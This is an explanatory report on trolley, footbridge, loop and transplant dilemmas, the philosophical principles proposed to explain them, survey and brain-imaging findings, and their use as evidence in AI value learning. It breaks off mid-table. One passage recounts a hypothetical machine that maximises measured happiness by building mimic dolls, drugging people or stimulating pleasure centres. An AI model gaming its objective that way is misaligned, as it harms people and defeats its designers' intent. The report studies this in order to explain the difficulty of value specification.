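# Trolley and Footbridge Hypotheticals as Evidence of Human Values

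## What are trolley and footbridge cases, and what is value learning?

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when someone may kill one person to save several others. It arises from sacrificial dilemmas, hypotheticals in which harming one person would prevent greater harm to others. The best-known pair involves a runaway trolley heading for five people. In the first case, a bystander can turn it towards one person instead. In the second, the bystander can stop it by pushing a large man into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, but most people accept turning the trolley and reject pushing the man. Philosophers have argued since the late 1960s about what, if anything, could justify the difference.

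The British philosopher Philippa Foot started the discussion in 1967 with a few lines about a tram driver in a paper on abortion. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, named the problem in 1976 and wrote several of the cases that people still use. Lillehammer notes in *The Trolley Problem*, a collection of philosophers' essays, that some writers now apply the label to almost any schematic thought experiment in which a few actors choose among a few actions with fixed outcomes. Psychologists have studied responses to such cases intensively since about 2001, and some researchers in artificial intelligence treat the answers as data about human values. These researchers are working on value learning, which means building a machine that infers what people value from evidence such as choices, answers or feedback.

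### Five cases

*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985, Yale Law Journal) gave Switch its standard form. You are walking beside a trolley track. A trolley's brakes have failed, its driver has fainted, and five workmen are on the track ahead. You can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman, or do nothing and let it kill the five.

In Footbridge, you are standing on a bridge over the track, next to a very large man who is leaning over the railing. The trolley will pass under the bridge and kill five workmen on the far side unless something heavy lands in front of it. A small push would send the man onto the track, killing him and saving the five.

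Loop is a version of Switch in which the side track curves back to join the main one, so a trolley sent down it could reach the five from the other direction. The one workman on the side track is large enough for his body to stop the trolley, and without him there, throwing the switch would save nobody.

The Serum case is older and less detailed. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined several dangerously ill people who will live only if someone kills a certain individual and makes a serum from the dead body. Foot described the case in one sentence, without specifying an exact number of patients or a deadline.

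Thomson's Transplant case is similar but more detailed. A surgeon whose transplants never fail has five patients who will die today without new organs: two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and the young man sympathizes but refuses. The surgeon can cut him up anyway or let the five die.

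Anyone who answers these cases has to assume that the outcomes are certain, the agent has only two options, the people at risk are strangers, and there is no time to look for something better. Foot and Thomson spelled out some of these conditions and left others to convention. Thomson's agent in Footbridge knows of a "certain way" to stop the trolley, for instance, but neither author says that the people are strangers; readers learn only their jobs, their size or their illness. This condition matters because a personal relationship changes the question. When Frank Chapman Sharp put an early trolley-like case to undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin in 1905, the person on the other track was the switchman's own child. Transplant fits these conditions least well, because a surgeon has professional duties to everyone in the story. Footbridge has no such roles, and Lillehammer suggests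 that this is why it replaced the medical case as the usual contrast.

Foot saw that the certainty was artificial. In real life, the man on the narrow track might find a foothold in the tunnel wall and cling on as the tram passed, and the driver would hardly get off to kill him. Thomson added that the verdict in Switch holds only if other things are equal. The five might, for example, be gangsters who had put the one workman on the side track themselves. A respondent who imagines a foothold or gangsters is answering a different question from the one asked.

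### Killing, letting die and two kinds of moral view

To kill someone is, roughly, to cause their death by one's own action. To let someone die is to not step in when one could stop a sequence of events, already under way, that leads to their death. Foot's example of allowing something to happen was leaving a tap to leak when one could stop it. In Switch, a bystander can throw the switch and kill one person, or do nothing and let five die. Footbridge, Loop, Serum and Transplant involve the same choice, so the distinction between killing and letting die cannot by itself explain why people accept killing the one in Switch but reject it in Footbridge.

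Foot's tram driver, by contrast, kills the five if he fails to steer away, because he has driven a tram into them. Thomson agreed, and pointed out that he would kill them by just sitting there. So whether an agent kills doesn't depend on whether the agent moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that it doesn't depend on what the agent intends either. A motorist who swerves into one pedestrian to avoid a larger number has killed without intending a death, while someone who watches a child drown in order to inherit a fortune intends the death but only allows it. The doctrine in Foot's title, which does concern intention, is the view that one may sometimes bring about, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that one may not intend as an end or a means.

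Two broad families of moral theory, consequentialism and deontology, bear on these cases. Consequentialists judge a choice by its results. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, judge results by the total happiness or welfare of everyone. If nothing matters in Transplant beyond five lives saved and one lost, consequentialism permits and even requires the surgeon to kill the young man, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains. The same reasoning permits the push in Footbridge. Deontologists hold that some choices are wrong however good their results. On the familiar strict versions of deontology, no one may kill an innocent person, even to prevent other people from committing several such killings.

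A single answer does not show which moral theory a person holds. Many deontologists allow the bystander to turn the trolley because doing so redirects a threat that already exists. Some consequentialists assess general rules instead of single acts, and they can condemn the surgeon because having a rule against killing patients does more good than not having one. In this report, "consequentialist response" therefore means only the answer that minimises total harm, and "deontological response" means only the answer that refuses to do the harm, whatever the respondent's reason. Someone who would turn the trolley but not push the man gives one response of each type, and may hold a single consistent view that supports both.

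Many respondents answer from what philosophers call a case intuition, a judgment about a particular case that they do not consciously derive from a principle. McMahan (2013), in *Moral Intuition*, defines moral intuitions in nearly these terms, as judgments that do not result from inference. He adds that an intuition about a complicated case may form only after long study, and that religious upbringing can shape people's intuitions, as can, gradually, commitment to a moral theory. One person might say no to Footbridge because the push simply strikes her as wrong, and another because he has deduced from a divine command that it is wrong. Only the first has an intuition about the case, but a questionnaire would record the same answer for both.

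### Value learning

The case for value learning begins with how hard it is to give a machine a good goal. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a machine of superhuman intelligence whose designers ask it to remove cancer from patients without harming them. Nothing in that instruction rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people as test subjects, though the designers would object to both.

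Specifying more of what people want helps less than one might expect. Soares considers a proposal to build a system that recognises happiness from faces, voices and posture, and then acts to produce as much of it as possible. The easiest way to score well would be to manufacture vast numbers of small mechanical dolls that mimic happy people. If the designers insist on real humans, the next-best plan is to drug them. If the designers also forbid drugs, the next is to manipulate the brain's pleasure centres directly. Each new rule blocks one plan without changing the system's goal. To make the system safe, the designers would need to correctly specify everything people care about and how those things trade off.

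*The Evolutionary Origin of Values (2026)* argues that people are not aware enough of their own value system to dictate it to a machine. It also makes the more common point about complexity.

Soares suggests an alternative modelled on how programs learn to recognise cats in videos. Hardly anyone could write a formal rule that picks out a cat, so engineers train the programs on labelled examples. Perhaps a machine could learn which outcomes are good in a similar way, from outcomes that people have already rated. Later researchers have kept the idea and widened the evidence. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences (2025)* also argues that goals written by hand are prone to error, and infers the values of a whole group from its members' choices. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2026)* distinguishes identifying which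 values bear on a decision from estimating how people rank those values, which can be done using their observed decisions, their texts or conversations with them.

Chatbots already go through a version of value learning called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a language model's responses, and training adjusts the model to produce more of what they approve of. The process usually learns a score for responses, with no explicit link to honesty, fairness or any other named value.

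Most value-learning methods work from behaviour, but de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about much more than their actions can show. Almost nobody ever has to decide whom a runaway vehicle will hit, so researchers have almost no behaviour to observe, but they can ask people about hypothetical cases. Asking is one form of elicitation, the general name for any procedure that gets people to reveal their values.

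### How a Footbridge answer becomes a data point

Someone has to turn a story into data before a machine can learn from it. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making (2018)* shows one way to do this, using answers from Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash. It represents each scenario as a list of numbers describing who was at risk, and each visitor's choice as a 0 or a 1.

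Footbridge has the same form. Suppose a respondent reads Switch and Footbridge, is asked "May the agent do this?" after each, and answers yes to Switch and no to Footbridge. A researcher might record the following.

| Case | Deaths if the agent acts | Deaths if the agent does not | Agent shoves someone | One person's body stops the trolley | Answer (1 = yes, 0 = no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
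| Footbridge | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Footbridge row is one data point that pairs a description, (1, 5, 1, 1), with an answer, 0. Given many such rows, a program can look for the column weights that best explain the answers.

Even two rows provide some information. The death counts are the same in both, so if the table has left nothing out, the change of answer must come from the shove or from the use of the man's body. These rows can't show which, because the two features change together. Soares retells a machine-learning parable about the same problem. A program seemed to have learned to spot tanks hidden among trees, but it had learned to tell dark pictures from bright ones, because the pictures with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and the pictures without them on a sunny one. An answer to Loop would help separate the shove from the use of the body, since in Loop the man's body stops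 the trolley and nobody shoves him. It would not help with a respondent who said no because he doubted that any man could stop a trolley, a doubt the table doesn't record.

### Three things an answer might be evidence of

The 0 in the Footbridge row might show what the respondent would do on a real bridge or something the respondent values. It might also be evidence that pushing the man is wrong. These are separate claims, and a person's answers can be good evidence for one of them and poor evidence for the others.

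Hardly any respondent has stood on such a bridge, so an answer about what they would do there is a prediction of their own conduct, and it may be wrong. They may freeze at the railing or push in a panic, contrary to what they sincerely think is right.

Values are harder to identify, because an answer can have sources that the respondent would not defend. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles (2019)* raises this worry about the Moral Machine answers. Researchers had used those answers to infer how much visitors favoured saving, say, a young person over an old one, or a female over a male. But visitors may have answered from personal desires and prejudices, without considering equality or justice, and treating such preferences as values confuses the two. Similarly, a no to Footbridge might express respect for the man on the bridge, squeamishness about touching him, or a wish to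 look decent in front of the experimenter.

A whole population could share a mistaken moral judgment, so counting the people who share an intuition can't settle what is morally right. In 1985, Thomson accepted that the bystander in Switch may turn the trolley. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomson argued in 2008 that this widely shared judgment was wrong and that the bystander may not turn it. Other philosophers have defended the earlier view.

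The wording of the question affects which of these claims an answer can support. *R.U.Psycho? (2025)*, which concerns psychological testing of language models, uses the driver's version of the trolley story in two forms. One asks whether turning the trolley is morally permissible, and the other requires the participant to choose whether to turn it. "Permissible" means only that turning would not be wrong. Thomson found that everyone she asked about the driver agreed that he may turn the trolley. Some thought he must, while others denied that and felt uneasy about his turning it at all. Someone in the uneasy group could consistently say that turning is permissible and choose not to turn. A data set that counts a yes to the first question as "would turn" would misrepresent that person.

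A designer who wants to predict what drivers will do in an emergency needs evidence about their behavior, and can check the prediction against what drivers later do. A person's values matter more when a machine acts on their behalf, and the designer can check the inferred values against the person's other choices and what they say after thinking it over. A designer who claims that the machine acts rightly has to argue for that claim, because observing the respondent can't settle it.

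## How do philosophers build these cases, and what for?

Philosophers design these cases mainly to argue about what is right. They usually write two cases that differ in one feature but in which the same numbers of people live and die, then see whether the verdict changes. If it does, a good moral principle ought to explain why. When two principles explain it equally well, someone looks for another case in which they imply different verdicts. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, explains why the cases look so artificial by comparing them to scientific experiments. In real life people ought to look for a way to save everybody, but a case that offered one would not help anyone choose between theories.

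Foot thought that people were confused about abortion partly because they were unsure of the status of the fetus, and partly because they were unsure what anyone may do when people's interests conflict. She invented parallel cases about adults and children so that she could set aside the first question and study the second.

### Foot's two pairs

In the first pair, a judge faces rioters who will kill five hostages unless a culprit is found for a crime. Nobody knows who committed it, so the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot compared this case with one in which a pilot must choose where to crash, then replaced the pilot with the driver of a runaway tram so that both cases would trade one man's life for five. She assumed that the driver should steer towards the one man, and that most of us would be appalled at the framing.

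The numbers now match, but the judge, unlike the driver, also corrupts the course of justice. Foot therefore imagined a private individual who kills an innocent man and passes him off as the criminal. That is still horrifying, so the corruption of justice can't be the whole explanation. Much of this method consists of making small adjustments like this one.

The second pair of cases is medical. In one, doctors are about to give a patient a massive, lifesaving dose of a scarce drug when five more patients arrive, each of whom needs only a fifth of that dose. In the other, Serum, several dangerously ill people can be saved only by killing one person and making a serum from his body. Foot thought that we would give the drug to the five and let the one die, but that we would not kill the person in Serum.

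The doctrine of double effect explains both pairs by distinguishing intended harms from foreseen side effects. The driver foresees that the man on the track will die but does not need him to die. The judge needs his victim dead and would have to kill him some other way if hanging failed. The doctors who withhold the drug would be glad if the patient recovered without it, whereas those who make the serum need a corpse.

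The doctrine of double effect also protects people from blackmail. Suppose a tyrant will torture five men unless we torture one. If only the total suffering mattered, anyone willing to threaten something worse could make it our duty to do something terrible. Someone who accepts the doctrine can refuse, because they only foresee the five men's suffering, which the tyrant intends.

Foot had once found these arguments conclusive, but she changed her mind when she saw that the distinction between negative and positive duties gives the same verdicts. Negative duties are duties not to injure people, for instance by killing or robbing them. Positive duties are duties to help people, and Foot held that they are generally less strict. The tram driver has a negative duty to the five and another to the one, and since he can't keep both, he should do the least injury he can. The doctors with the scarce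 drug are choosing whom to help, so they can help the larger number. But it is wrong to carry out the judge's plan, make the serum or meet the tyrant's demand, because each means injuring someone to help others.

The two explanations had done equally well so far, so Foot needed a case that only one of them could explain. Hospital staff can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom they can't move. His death would be a side effect that helps nobody, like the death of the man on the tram track. Manufacturing the gas nevertheless seems wrong, and Foot's explanation was that the staff would be injuring one person to aid others.

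This does not refute double effect, which says only that people may *sometimes* bring about as a side effect what they may not intend. A defender can agree that making the gas is wrong for some other reason. But that reason would then explain the verdict, and Foot concluded that intention plays only a subsidiary part in these cases. She also suspected that some of the doctrine's appeal comes from probability, since someone who aims at a death usually makes it more certain than someone who risks one. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (2014) examines whether attacking a person directly differs morally from harming her as a side effect once such differences in probability are set aside.

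### The bystander and the bridge

Thomson first attacked Foot's answer in 1976, with a case in which a trolley's driver shouts that the brakes have failed and dies of shock. A passenger called Frank can turn the trolley from five people onto one. If Frank does nothing, he lets five people die, and if he turns it, he kills one, so Foot's stricter duty seems to forbid him to turn it. Thomson assumed that anyone who would let the driver turn the trolley would let Frank turn it too. *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases*, a set of course notes, reduces her argument to two premises: the driver differs morally from the transplant surgeon, but not from Frank. Foot's principle conflicts with these premises because it groups Frank with the surgeon.

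In 1985 Thomson replaced the passenger with the bystander of Switch, who has even less to do with the trolley. She then countered one possible defense of Foot's view, the suggestion that what matters is how many people the agent will have killed in the end. Thomson imagined that the surgeon in Transplant had poisoned his five patients to inherit their money and now repents. He still may not cut up the young man, even though he will have killed five people if he does not operate and only one if he does.

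Footbridge allows a closer comparison with Switch because the bystander in each case must choose between killing one person and letting five die. If pushing the man is wrong and turning the trolley is not, the explanation must be in *how* the agent kills and saves. Kamm adds a variation in which the driver is back in the cab, heading for the five, and can press a button that topples a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The driver would be killing one person instead of killing five, which Foot's principle seems to allow, but Kamm thinks it would be wrong to press the button. If she is right, Foot's principle permits too much in the driver's case, as well as forbidding too much for the bystander in Switch. Her variation is also evidence against the idea that toppling the man is wrong only when the agent pushes him by hand.

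Thomson's own answer in 1976 was that it matters whether the agent redistributes a threat by doing something to the threat or by doing something to a person. In 1985 she put it in terms of rights. An agent may kill one to save five if two conditions hold:

- The agent saves the five by making the thing that already threatens them threaten the one instead.
- The means of doing this do not themselves infringe any stringent right of the one.

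Transplant fails the first condition because organ failure threatens the five patients, and the surgeon does not transfer that threat to the young man. The gas case also fails it, since the fumes are a new danger. Footbridge passes the first condition but fails the second, because shoving someone off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. Sending a trolley onto a side track, by contrast, wrongs nobody if it happens to miss the man there.

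An obvious objection is that the bystander on the bridge might not need to shove the man. If the man were leaning on a low handrail, the bystander could topple him by wobbling it, and wobbling a handrail infringes nobody's rights. Thomson replied that an agent's means include everything the agent must bring about for the plan to work. The wobble saves the five only by toppling the man, so toppling him is part of the means.

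Thomson included the word "stringent" to allow for smaller infringements. If the bystander has to cross the workman's land to reach the switch, or borrow his nail file to work it, most people she consulted thought that he could go ahead. The boundary is not sharp. In another version, the side track has been out of use for ten years, and the mayor has put picnic tables on it and promised convalescents from the local hospital that no trolley will ever come that way. The mayor is now standing at the switch while one convalescent eats lunch on the track. Thomson thought that the mayor plainly may not turn the trolley, and was surprised that some people disagreed. She also admitted that she did not see clearly *why* there should be a special permission to redirect existing threats, although the idea fitted the verdicts and she found it plausible.

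### Loop and the idea of using someone

A simpler explanation of Footbridge is that the agent uses the man. Thomson considered this explanation and proposed that an agent uses one person to save five only if the agent could not have saved the five without that person there. The surgeon could not have saved his patients without the young man, but the bystander in Switch could still have turned the trolley onto an empty track.

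Thomson gave up this explanation because of Loop. In Loop, the bystander could not save the five without the workman's body, so he uses the workman, by the same test that condemns the surgeon. Thomson granted that some people are more uncomfortable with Loop than with Switch, but she could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference. If turning the trolley is permissible in both, then using someone can't be what makes Transplant wrong.

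The same goes for double effect, provided that the bystander in Loop intends the collision. He seems to, because he has no reason to turn the trolley unless it hits the man. A defender of the doctrine can accept this and say that turning the trolley in Loop is wrong, which means the extra track matters after all. Kamm argues instead that the bystander does not intend the collision but takes advantage of it, since his action causes it anyway. He turns the trolley to get it away from the five, and he is willing to do so only because the collision will stop it from coming back. On her view, he would be wrong to give the trolley an extra push just to make sure it hit the man.

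Philosophers can draw distinctions this fine because nobody has settled how to describe what an agent intends. Foot illustrated the difficulty with a group of cave explorers who are trapped by rising water because a fat man is stuck in the cave's mouth. They have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to claim that they intend only to blow him out of the cave and that his death is a side effect. But she also thought that supporters of double effect would struggle to say how close a result must be to the agent's aim before it counts as part of that aim. The person who pushes the man in Footbridge could similarly claim not to intend his death, since the pusher needs only a heavy object on the track and would be glad if the man survived.

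### Thomson changes her mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson argued for reversing her verdict on Switch. Shaver (2011) sets out her reasoning in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*. She starts with a version of the case that adds a third option. The bystander can do nothing, turn the trolley onto the workman, or turn it onto a left-hand track where he is standing. Thomson thought that he may not turn it onto the workman when he could turn it onto himself, but that morality does not require him to give up his life. If he is unwilling to, she concluded, he must let the five die.

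Thomson then removed the third option. She argued that a bystander who would not have sacrificed himself, given the chance, cannot decently sacrifice the workman. She added that even one who would have sacrificed himself may not turn the trolley, because the workman has not agreed to die and has no duty to agree.

The driver is in a different position, since he will kill five people unjustly if he fails to steer away. Thomson therefore returned to Foot's view that killing one is permissible as an alternative to killing five, but not as an alternative to letting five die. On this view, turning the trolley in Switch and pushing the man in Footbridge are both wrong, so there is no difference between them to explain. Most people think otherwise, she suggested, because their horror at a killing depends on how drastic the assault is, and turning a trolley seems mild. Kamm doubts this explanation.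 If the bystander could stop the runaway trolley only by steering a second trolley into it, and the second one would run somebody over on the way, he would still be merely turning a trolley, but she doubts that people would accept it.

Thomson's argument depends heavily on the three-option case, but not everyone shares her judgment about it. Di Nucci, in *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*, reports that when Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser put the case to the public, more respondents chose to turn the trolley onto the other person than chose either alternative. In Di Nucci's own survey, however, people who answered the three-option case first were much less willing to turn the trolley in Switch afterwards. This shows that the argument influences people, but not that it is sound.

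The philosopher William FitzPatrick replied to Thomson in 2009. By Shaver's account, he made two objections to her claim that the bystander may not kill the workman when he could kill himself instead. First, Thomson might be relying on other situations in which it is wrong to make someone else bear the burden of one's good deed, but we can't draw conclusions from those situations about harm that falls on someone as a side effect of diverting a threat. Second, she might be relying on the principle that the workman is the bystander's moral equal, but FitzPatrick thought a bystander could respect him as an equal and still turn the trolley. Shaver is not persuaded that these objections defeat Thomson's argument, because she could rest it on her verdict about the three-option case alone.

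FitzPatrick (2023), in *Shunted trolleys and other diversions*, tries to solve the original puzzle with minor revisions to Foot's theory. According to Lillehammer's *Introduction* to the collection, the solution rests on reasonable norms for sharing the risk of losing innocent life in public spaces. In 1985, Thomson rejected the related idea that track workmen accept the risk of being hit when they take the job. She pointed out that they agree to no such thing, and that turning the trolley would be just as permissible if all six people were young children. A norm that would be reasonable for everyone to live under may avoid this objection, since it need not depend on what anyone agreed to.

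Shaver's own objection is about a toenail. Suppose I would not accept a blackened toenail to save five lives. I could hardly feel entitled to blacken someone else's, but I ought to do it if that is what it takes to save the five. My unwillingness to give up my own toenail reflects badly on me, but it does not make the act wrong. Thomson could answer that I was required to give up my toenail, whereas nobody is required to give up his life. Kamm has an example without that difference. She thinks I may put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill somebody else, even though I would not do so, and would not have to, if it were going to bounce towards me. Shaver also notes that everyone knew all along that the workman had not consented, and most people still thought the bystander was permitted to turn the trolley.

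### Kamm's account

Kamm's positive theory starts from Foot's gas case, in which hospital staff could save five patients by making a gas whose fumes would kill another. Foot could explain why the staff may not make the gas while the tram driver may steer towards the one man, but her explanation fails when a bystander turns the trolley. Like the staff, the bystander would kill one person as a side effect rather than let five die, yet only the bystander may go ahead. Thomson would say that the fumes are a new threat. Kamm looks instead at how the means are related to the good they do.

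When the trolley is the only danger to the five, its moving away from them just *is* their becoming safe, with no further step needed. In Switch, then, the harm to the workman comes from something that already amounts to the five being safe. The gas is only a means to safety. Staff have to make it first, and it then causes the patients to recover, so the harm in that case comes from a tool for making people safe.

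Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm generalises this. In rough form, an agent may do something that harms a few if the harm results from the greater good itself, from part of that good, or from means that amount to achieving the good rather than merely causing it. An agent may not harm a few as a mere means to the good, or use mere means that directly harm them. The principle rules out pushing the man in Footbridge because the trolley stops by hitting him. The word "directly" matters because Kamm would allow using a harmless gas to cure the five even if it shifted the air currents and carried germs to someone else.

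Loop is harder, because the five survive only if the trolley hits the workman. Kamm asks what the hit is needed for. Turning the trolley removes the danger the five originally faced. The only remaining danger is that the trolley will come round again, which the turning itself created, so the collision merely preserves a safety the five already have. In another case, a tractor is also bearing down on the five, and the diverted trolley will hit a man whose body stops the tractor. The tractor would have killed the five even with the trolley turned away, so the man's death has to produce their safety rather than preserve it. Kamm thinks that turning the trolley may be permissible in Loop and impermissible in the tractor case.

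She thinks the principle reflects an idea about how people stand in relation to one another. In Switch, the agent substitutes the workman for the five as the person in danger. In Footbridge, the agent subordinates the man to the five by using him for their benefit. If she is right, it doesn't much matter whether a driver or a bystander turns the trolley, because the workman stands in the same relation to the five either way.

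Kamm does not claim that the principle is correct as it stands. Suppose a tractor also threatens the five, and the diverted trolley kills the man on the side track as a side effect and rolls over a switch that stops the tractor. Turning the trolley seems permissible. The principle does not permit it, however, because the tractor still endangers the five when the trolley turns away, so turning the trolley does not itself amount to their being safe. Her later version, the Doctrine of Productive Purity, keeps the central idea that goods brought about improperly are not justified.

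### Testing the principles

The table shows how each principle applies to the five cases. The top row gives the verdicts that Thomson (1985) and Kamm both wanted to explain.

| May the agent act? | Switch | Footbridge | Loop | Serum | Transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict to explain | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Minimise deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Double effect | Yes | No | No, if the agent intends the collision | No | No |
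| Killing one is worse than letting five die | No | No | No | No | No |
| Redirect a threat without infringing a stringent right | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Principle of Permissible Harm | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Thomson's 1985 proposal and Kamm's principle both fit every verdict in the original five cases, but they disagree about another of Kamm's cases. Five people are sitting on a large turntable in the path of a trolley that nobody can redirect. A bystander can turn it to move them out of the way, but their weight on the safe ground will start a rockslide that kills someone. Thomson's proposal forbids this because the rocks never threatened the five. Kamm's principle permits it because the death results from the five being safe. A respondent's answers to the original cases alone therefore can't show which of the two principles the respondent was following, if either.

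Adding cases would lead to agreement only if people agreed about the cases, and they disagree about many of them. G. E. M. Anscombe, replying to Foot in the same journal issue, denied that the doctors must give the scarce drug to the five. She asked which of the five could say that he was wronged if the doctors gave it to the one patient who needs it all. Helen Frowe and Peter Graham both think that the bystander in Switch may turn the trolley, but Frowe argues that he must and Graham argues that he need not. In *Tooley and the Trolley*, Fischer (1991) raises, but does not endorse, the possibility that saving the five is permissible in all of these cases, including Transplant. He calls this possibility scandalous.

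Agreement would also require terms that people can apply without first judging whether the act is permissible. If we call a right stringent only because infringing it seems wrong in Footbridge, we can't use its stringency to explain why infringing it is wrong. Thomson saw this problem when she discussed whether the workman in Switch has a right not to be hit. Anyone who says he lacks that right because turning the trolley is permissible can't then use the lack of it to explain why turning the trolley is permissible. But she did not expect phrases like "the same threat" to be precise. She thought it was enough if we are unsure how to apply them in the same cases in which we are unsure what the agent may do.

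Even if a principle fitted every verdict, philosophers would still need to explain why the feature it picks out matters morally. Kamm treats this as a separate stage of the work, and her idea of substitution and subordination begins to give such an explanation. Foot's principle is easier to defend here, since most people can see why not harming others should come before helping them, but it gives what most people consider the wrong answer in Switch. Thomson kept the principle in 2008 and gave up the common verdict, while Kamm looks for a more complicated principle that fits it. Comparing cases does not settle who is right, because the method has no rule for how much a verdict should count against a principle that seemed true before anyone thought of the case.

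## What do people answer, and why does the footbridge differ?

Psychologists measure how many people share the philosophers' verdicts on these cases and try to find out what produces those verdicts. The largest survey, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), used the Moral Machine website, which offered Switch, Loop and Footbridge in a "Classic" mode alongside its self-driving car dilemmas. Visitors saw the three cases in random order. For each case, two pictures showed what would happen if a man in blue acted and if he did nothing, and visitors chose what he should do.

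About 70,000 people in 42 countries answered all three dilemmas. On average across the countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country. Most respondents would turn the trolley in Loop, which Thomson thought permissible, but support was somewhat lower with the extra bit of track.

### How much the numbers vary

The order is more trustworthy than the percentages because the participants were self-selected visitors to a website that had gone viral. Of the about 20,000 who filled in an optional survey, three quarters were men, three quarters were under 32, and 73% had been to college. They also leaned left and were not very religious. Awad and colleagues point out that approval of sacrifice in cases like Footbridge seems to have risen over the decades, reaching roughly 45 to 60% among people born after 1990,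 so a young sample may have raised their figure.

Other groups approve of the push much less often. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked English-speaking philosophers around the world what one ought to do in Switch and Footbridge. In *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Gleichgerrcht and Young (2013) gave the same two cases to volunteers recruited online by word of mouth, and Transplant to a separate sample of 508.

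| Who chose or approved the sacrifice | Switch | Loop | Footbridge | Transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visitors (Awad and colleagues) | 81% | 72% | 51% | not asked |
| Philosophers (PhilPapers) | 63% | not asked | 22% | not asked |
| Online volunteers (Gleichgerrcht and Young) | 62% | not asked | 16% | 17% |

Part of the difference between the philosophers and the website's visitors comes from the answers they could choose. The philosophers could say that they were undecided, that the question was unclear or that there was no fact of the matter, but the visitors didn't have those options. Among philosophers who took a side, about 83% would switch, close to the website's figure, but only about 28% would push.

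The hospital setting does not seem to explain the low approval for Transplant. Gleichgerrcht and Young asked another group about redirecting toxic fumes from three patients' rooms into one patient's room, and 62% approved, the same share as for Switch. That fits Thomson's 1985 idea that people treat redirecting a threat as special.

Each of these percentages describes one case, and a smaller share of people would both turn the trolley and refuse to push. Of the 1,401 philosophers in the PhilPapers data who took a side on both cases, 690 (49%) would switch but not push, 26% would do both, and 24% would do neither. Among Gleichgerrcht and Young's volunteers, 45% would switch but not push and 38% would do neither. In both groups, about 1% or fewer would push but not switch. Switching but not pushing is therefore the most common pattern in both groups but not a majority in either, and any explanation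 of it must allow for the many people who answer differently.

Answers also differ by country. Awad and colleagues found that more people chose the sacrifice in countries with higher relational mobility, where people can more easily form new relationships and leave old ones. The correlations were 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge, and the association remained when they controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity. Asian countries account for most of it, since they vary a lot in mobility while the other countries cluster near the top. The gap between Loop and Footbridge also varied more across countries than the gap between Switch and Loop, which suggests that culture particularly influences answers to Footbridge.

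Awad and colleagues infer that basic cognitive processes explain the shared order better than cultural norms do. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they gave no evidence for this inference. The objection seems right, because every society has rules about violence, so people everywhere could have learned to object more to shoving a man to his death than to throwing a switch. The website also reached few people who live far from schools and the internet, and the results of the few studies of such people differ. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this research, reports that Indigenous people in a remote valley in Papua favoured consequentialist answers less strongly than Canadians did, whereas *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrifice among horticulturalists in Nicaragua.

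### An emotional reaction to pushing

The best-known explanation is the dual-process account of the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues. In this account, a fast, automatic emotional reaction against harming someone competes with slower, controlled reasoning about outcomes. Most people refuse to push the man because the thought of it sets off a strong emotional reaction. The thought of throwing a switch sets off a weaker one, so people usually decide by comparing five deaths with one.

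Greene's group published the first brain-imaging evidence in *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment (2001)*. When volunteers in a scanner considered dilemmas like Footbridge, activity rose in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in emotion and social behaviour (Harvard Gazette, 2007). People who said they would push also took longer to answer than people who refused. Scientific American's *Brain Imaging Hints at Emotion's Role in Moral Judgments* suggests the delay may be a sign that they were going against a first gut reaction.

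None of this shows that the emotion causes the refusal. A brain region can become more active because someone has judged an act wrong, and Greene's group later called the reaction times inconclusive. Patients with brain damage provide a better test, because the damage comes before the answer. Gleichgerrcht and Young cite studies in which people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who have blunted social emotions, were more likely than others to approve of harming one person to save many. They also cite an experiment on the reasoning half of the theory, in which a second mental task slowed people's consequentialist answers but not their deontological ones, as one would expect if only the consequentialist answers needed effort.

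Their own data suggest that people can decide to push in two ways. Some may feel the reaction and reason past it, while others may hardly feel it. Volunteers who would push the man scored 20.5 on a scale of empathic concern, which measures warmth and compassion for people in distress, while those who refused scored 24.4. The two groups were equally good at taking another person's perspective. Someone who would push may therefore feel less for the man without caring more about the five.

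### What is it about the push?

If a reaction to the push explains the difference, some feature of the story must trigger it. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, tested several candidates by changing Footbridge one feature at a time. They hypothesized that people object to personal force, which an agent applies when the agent's own muscles generate the force that hits the victim. Shoving someone with a pole counts as personal force, but pulling a lever that drops him through a trapdoor does not, because gravity supplies the force.

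The researchers recruited people in public places in New York and Boston. In the story, the man on the bridge wears a heavy backpack. Each person read one version and rated how acceptable the act was on a nine-point scale.

| How the man reaches the track | Agent near him | Agent touches him | Personal force | Mean rating |
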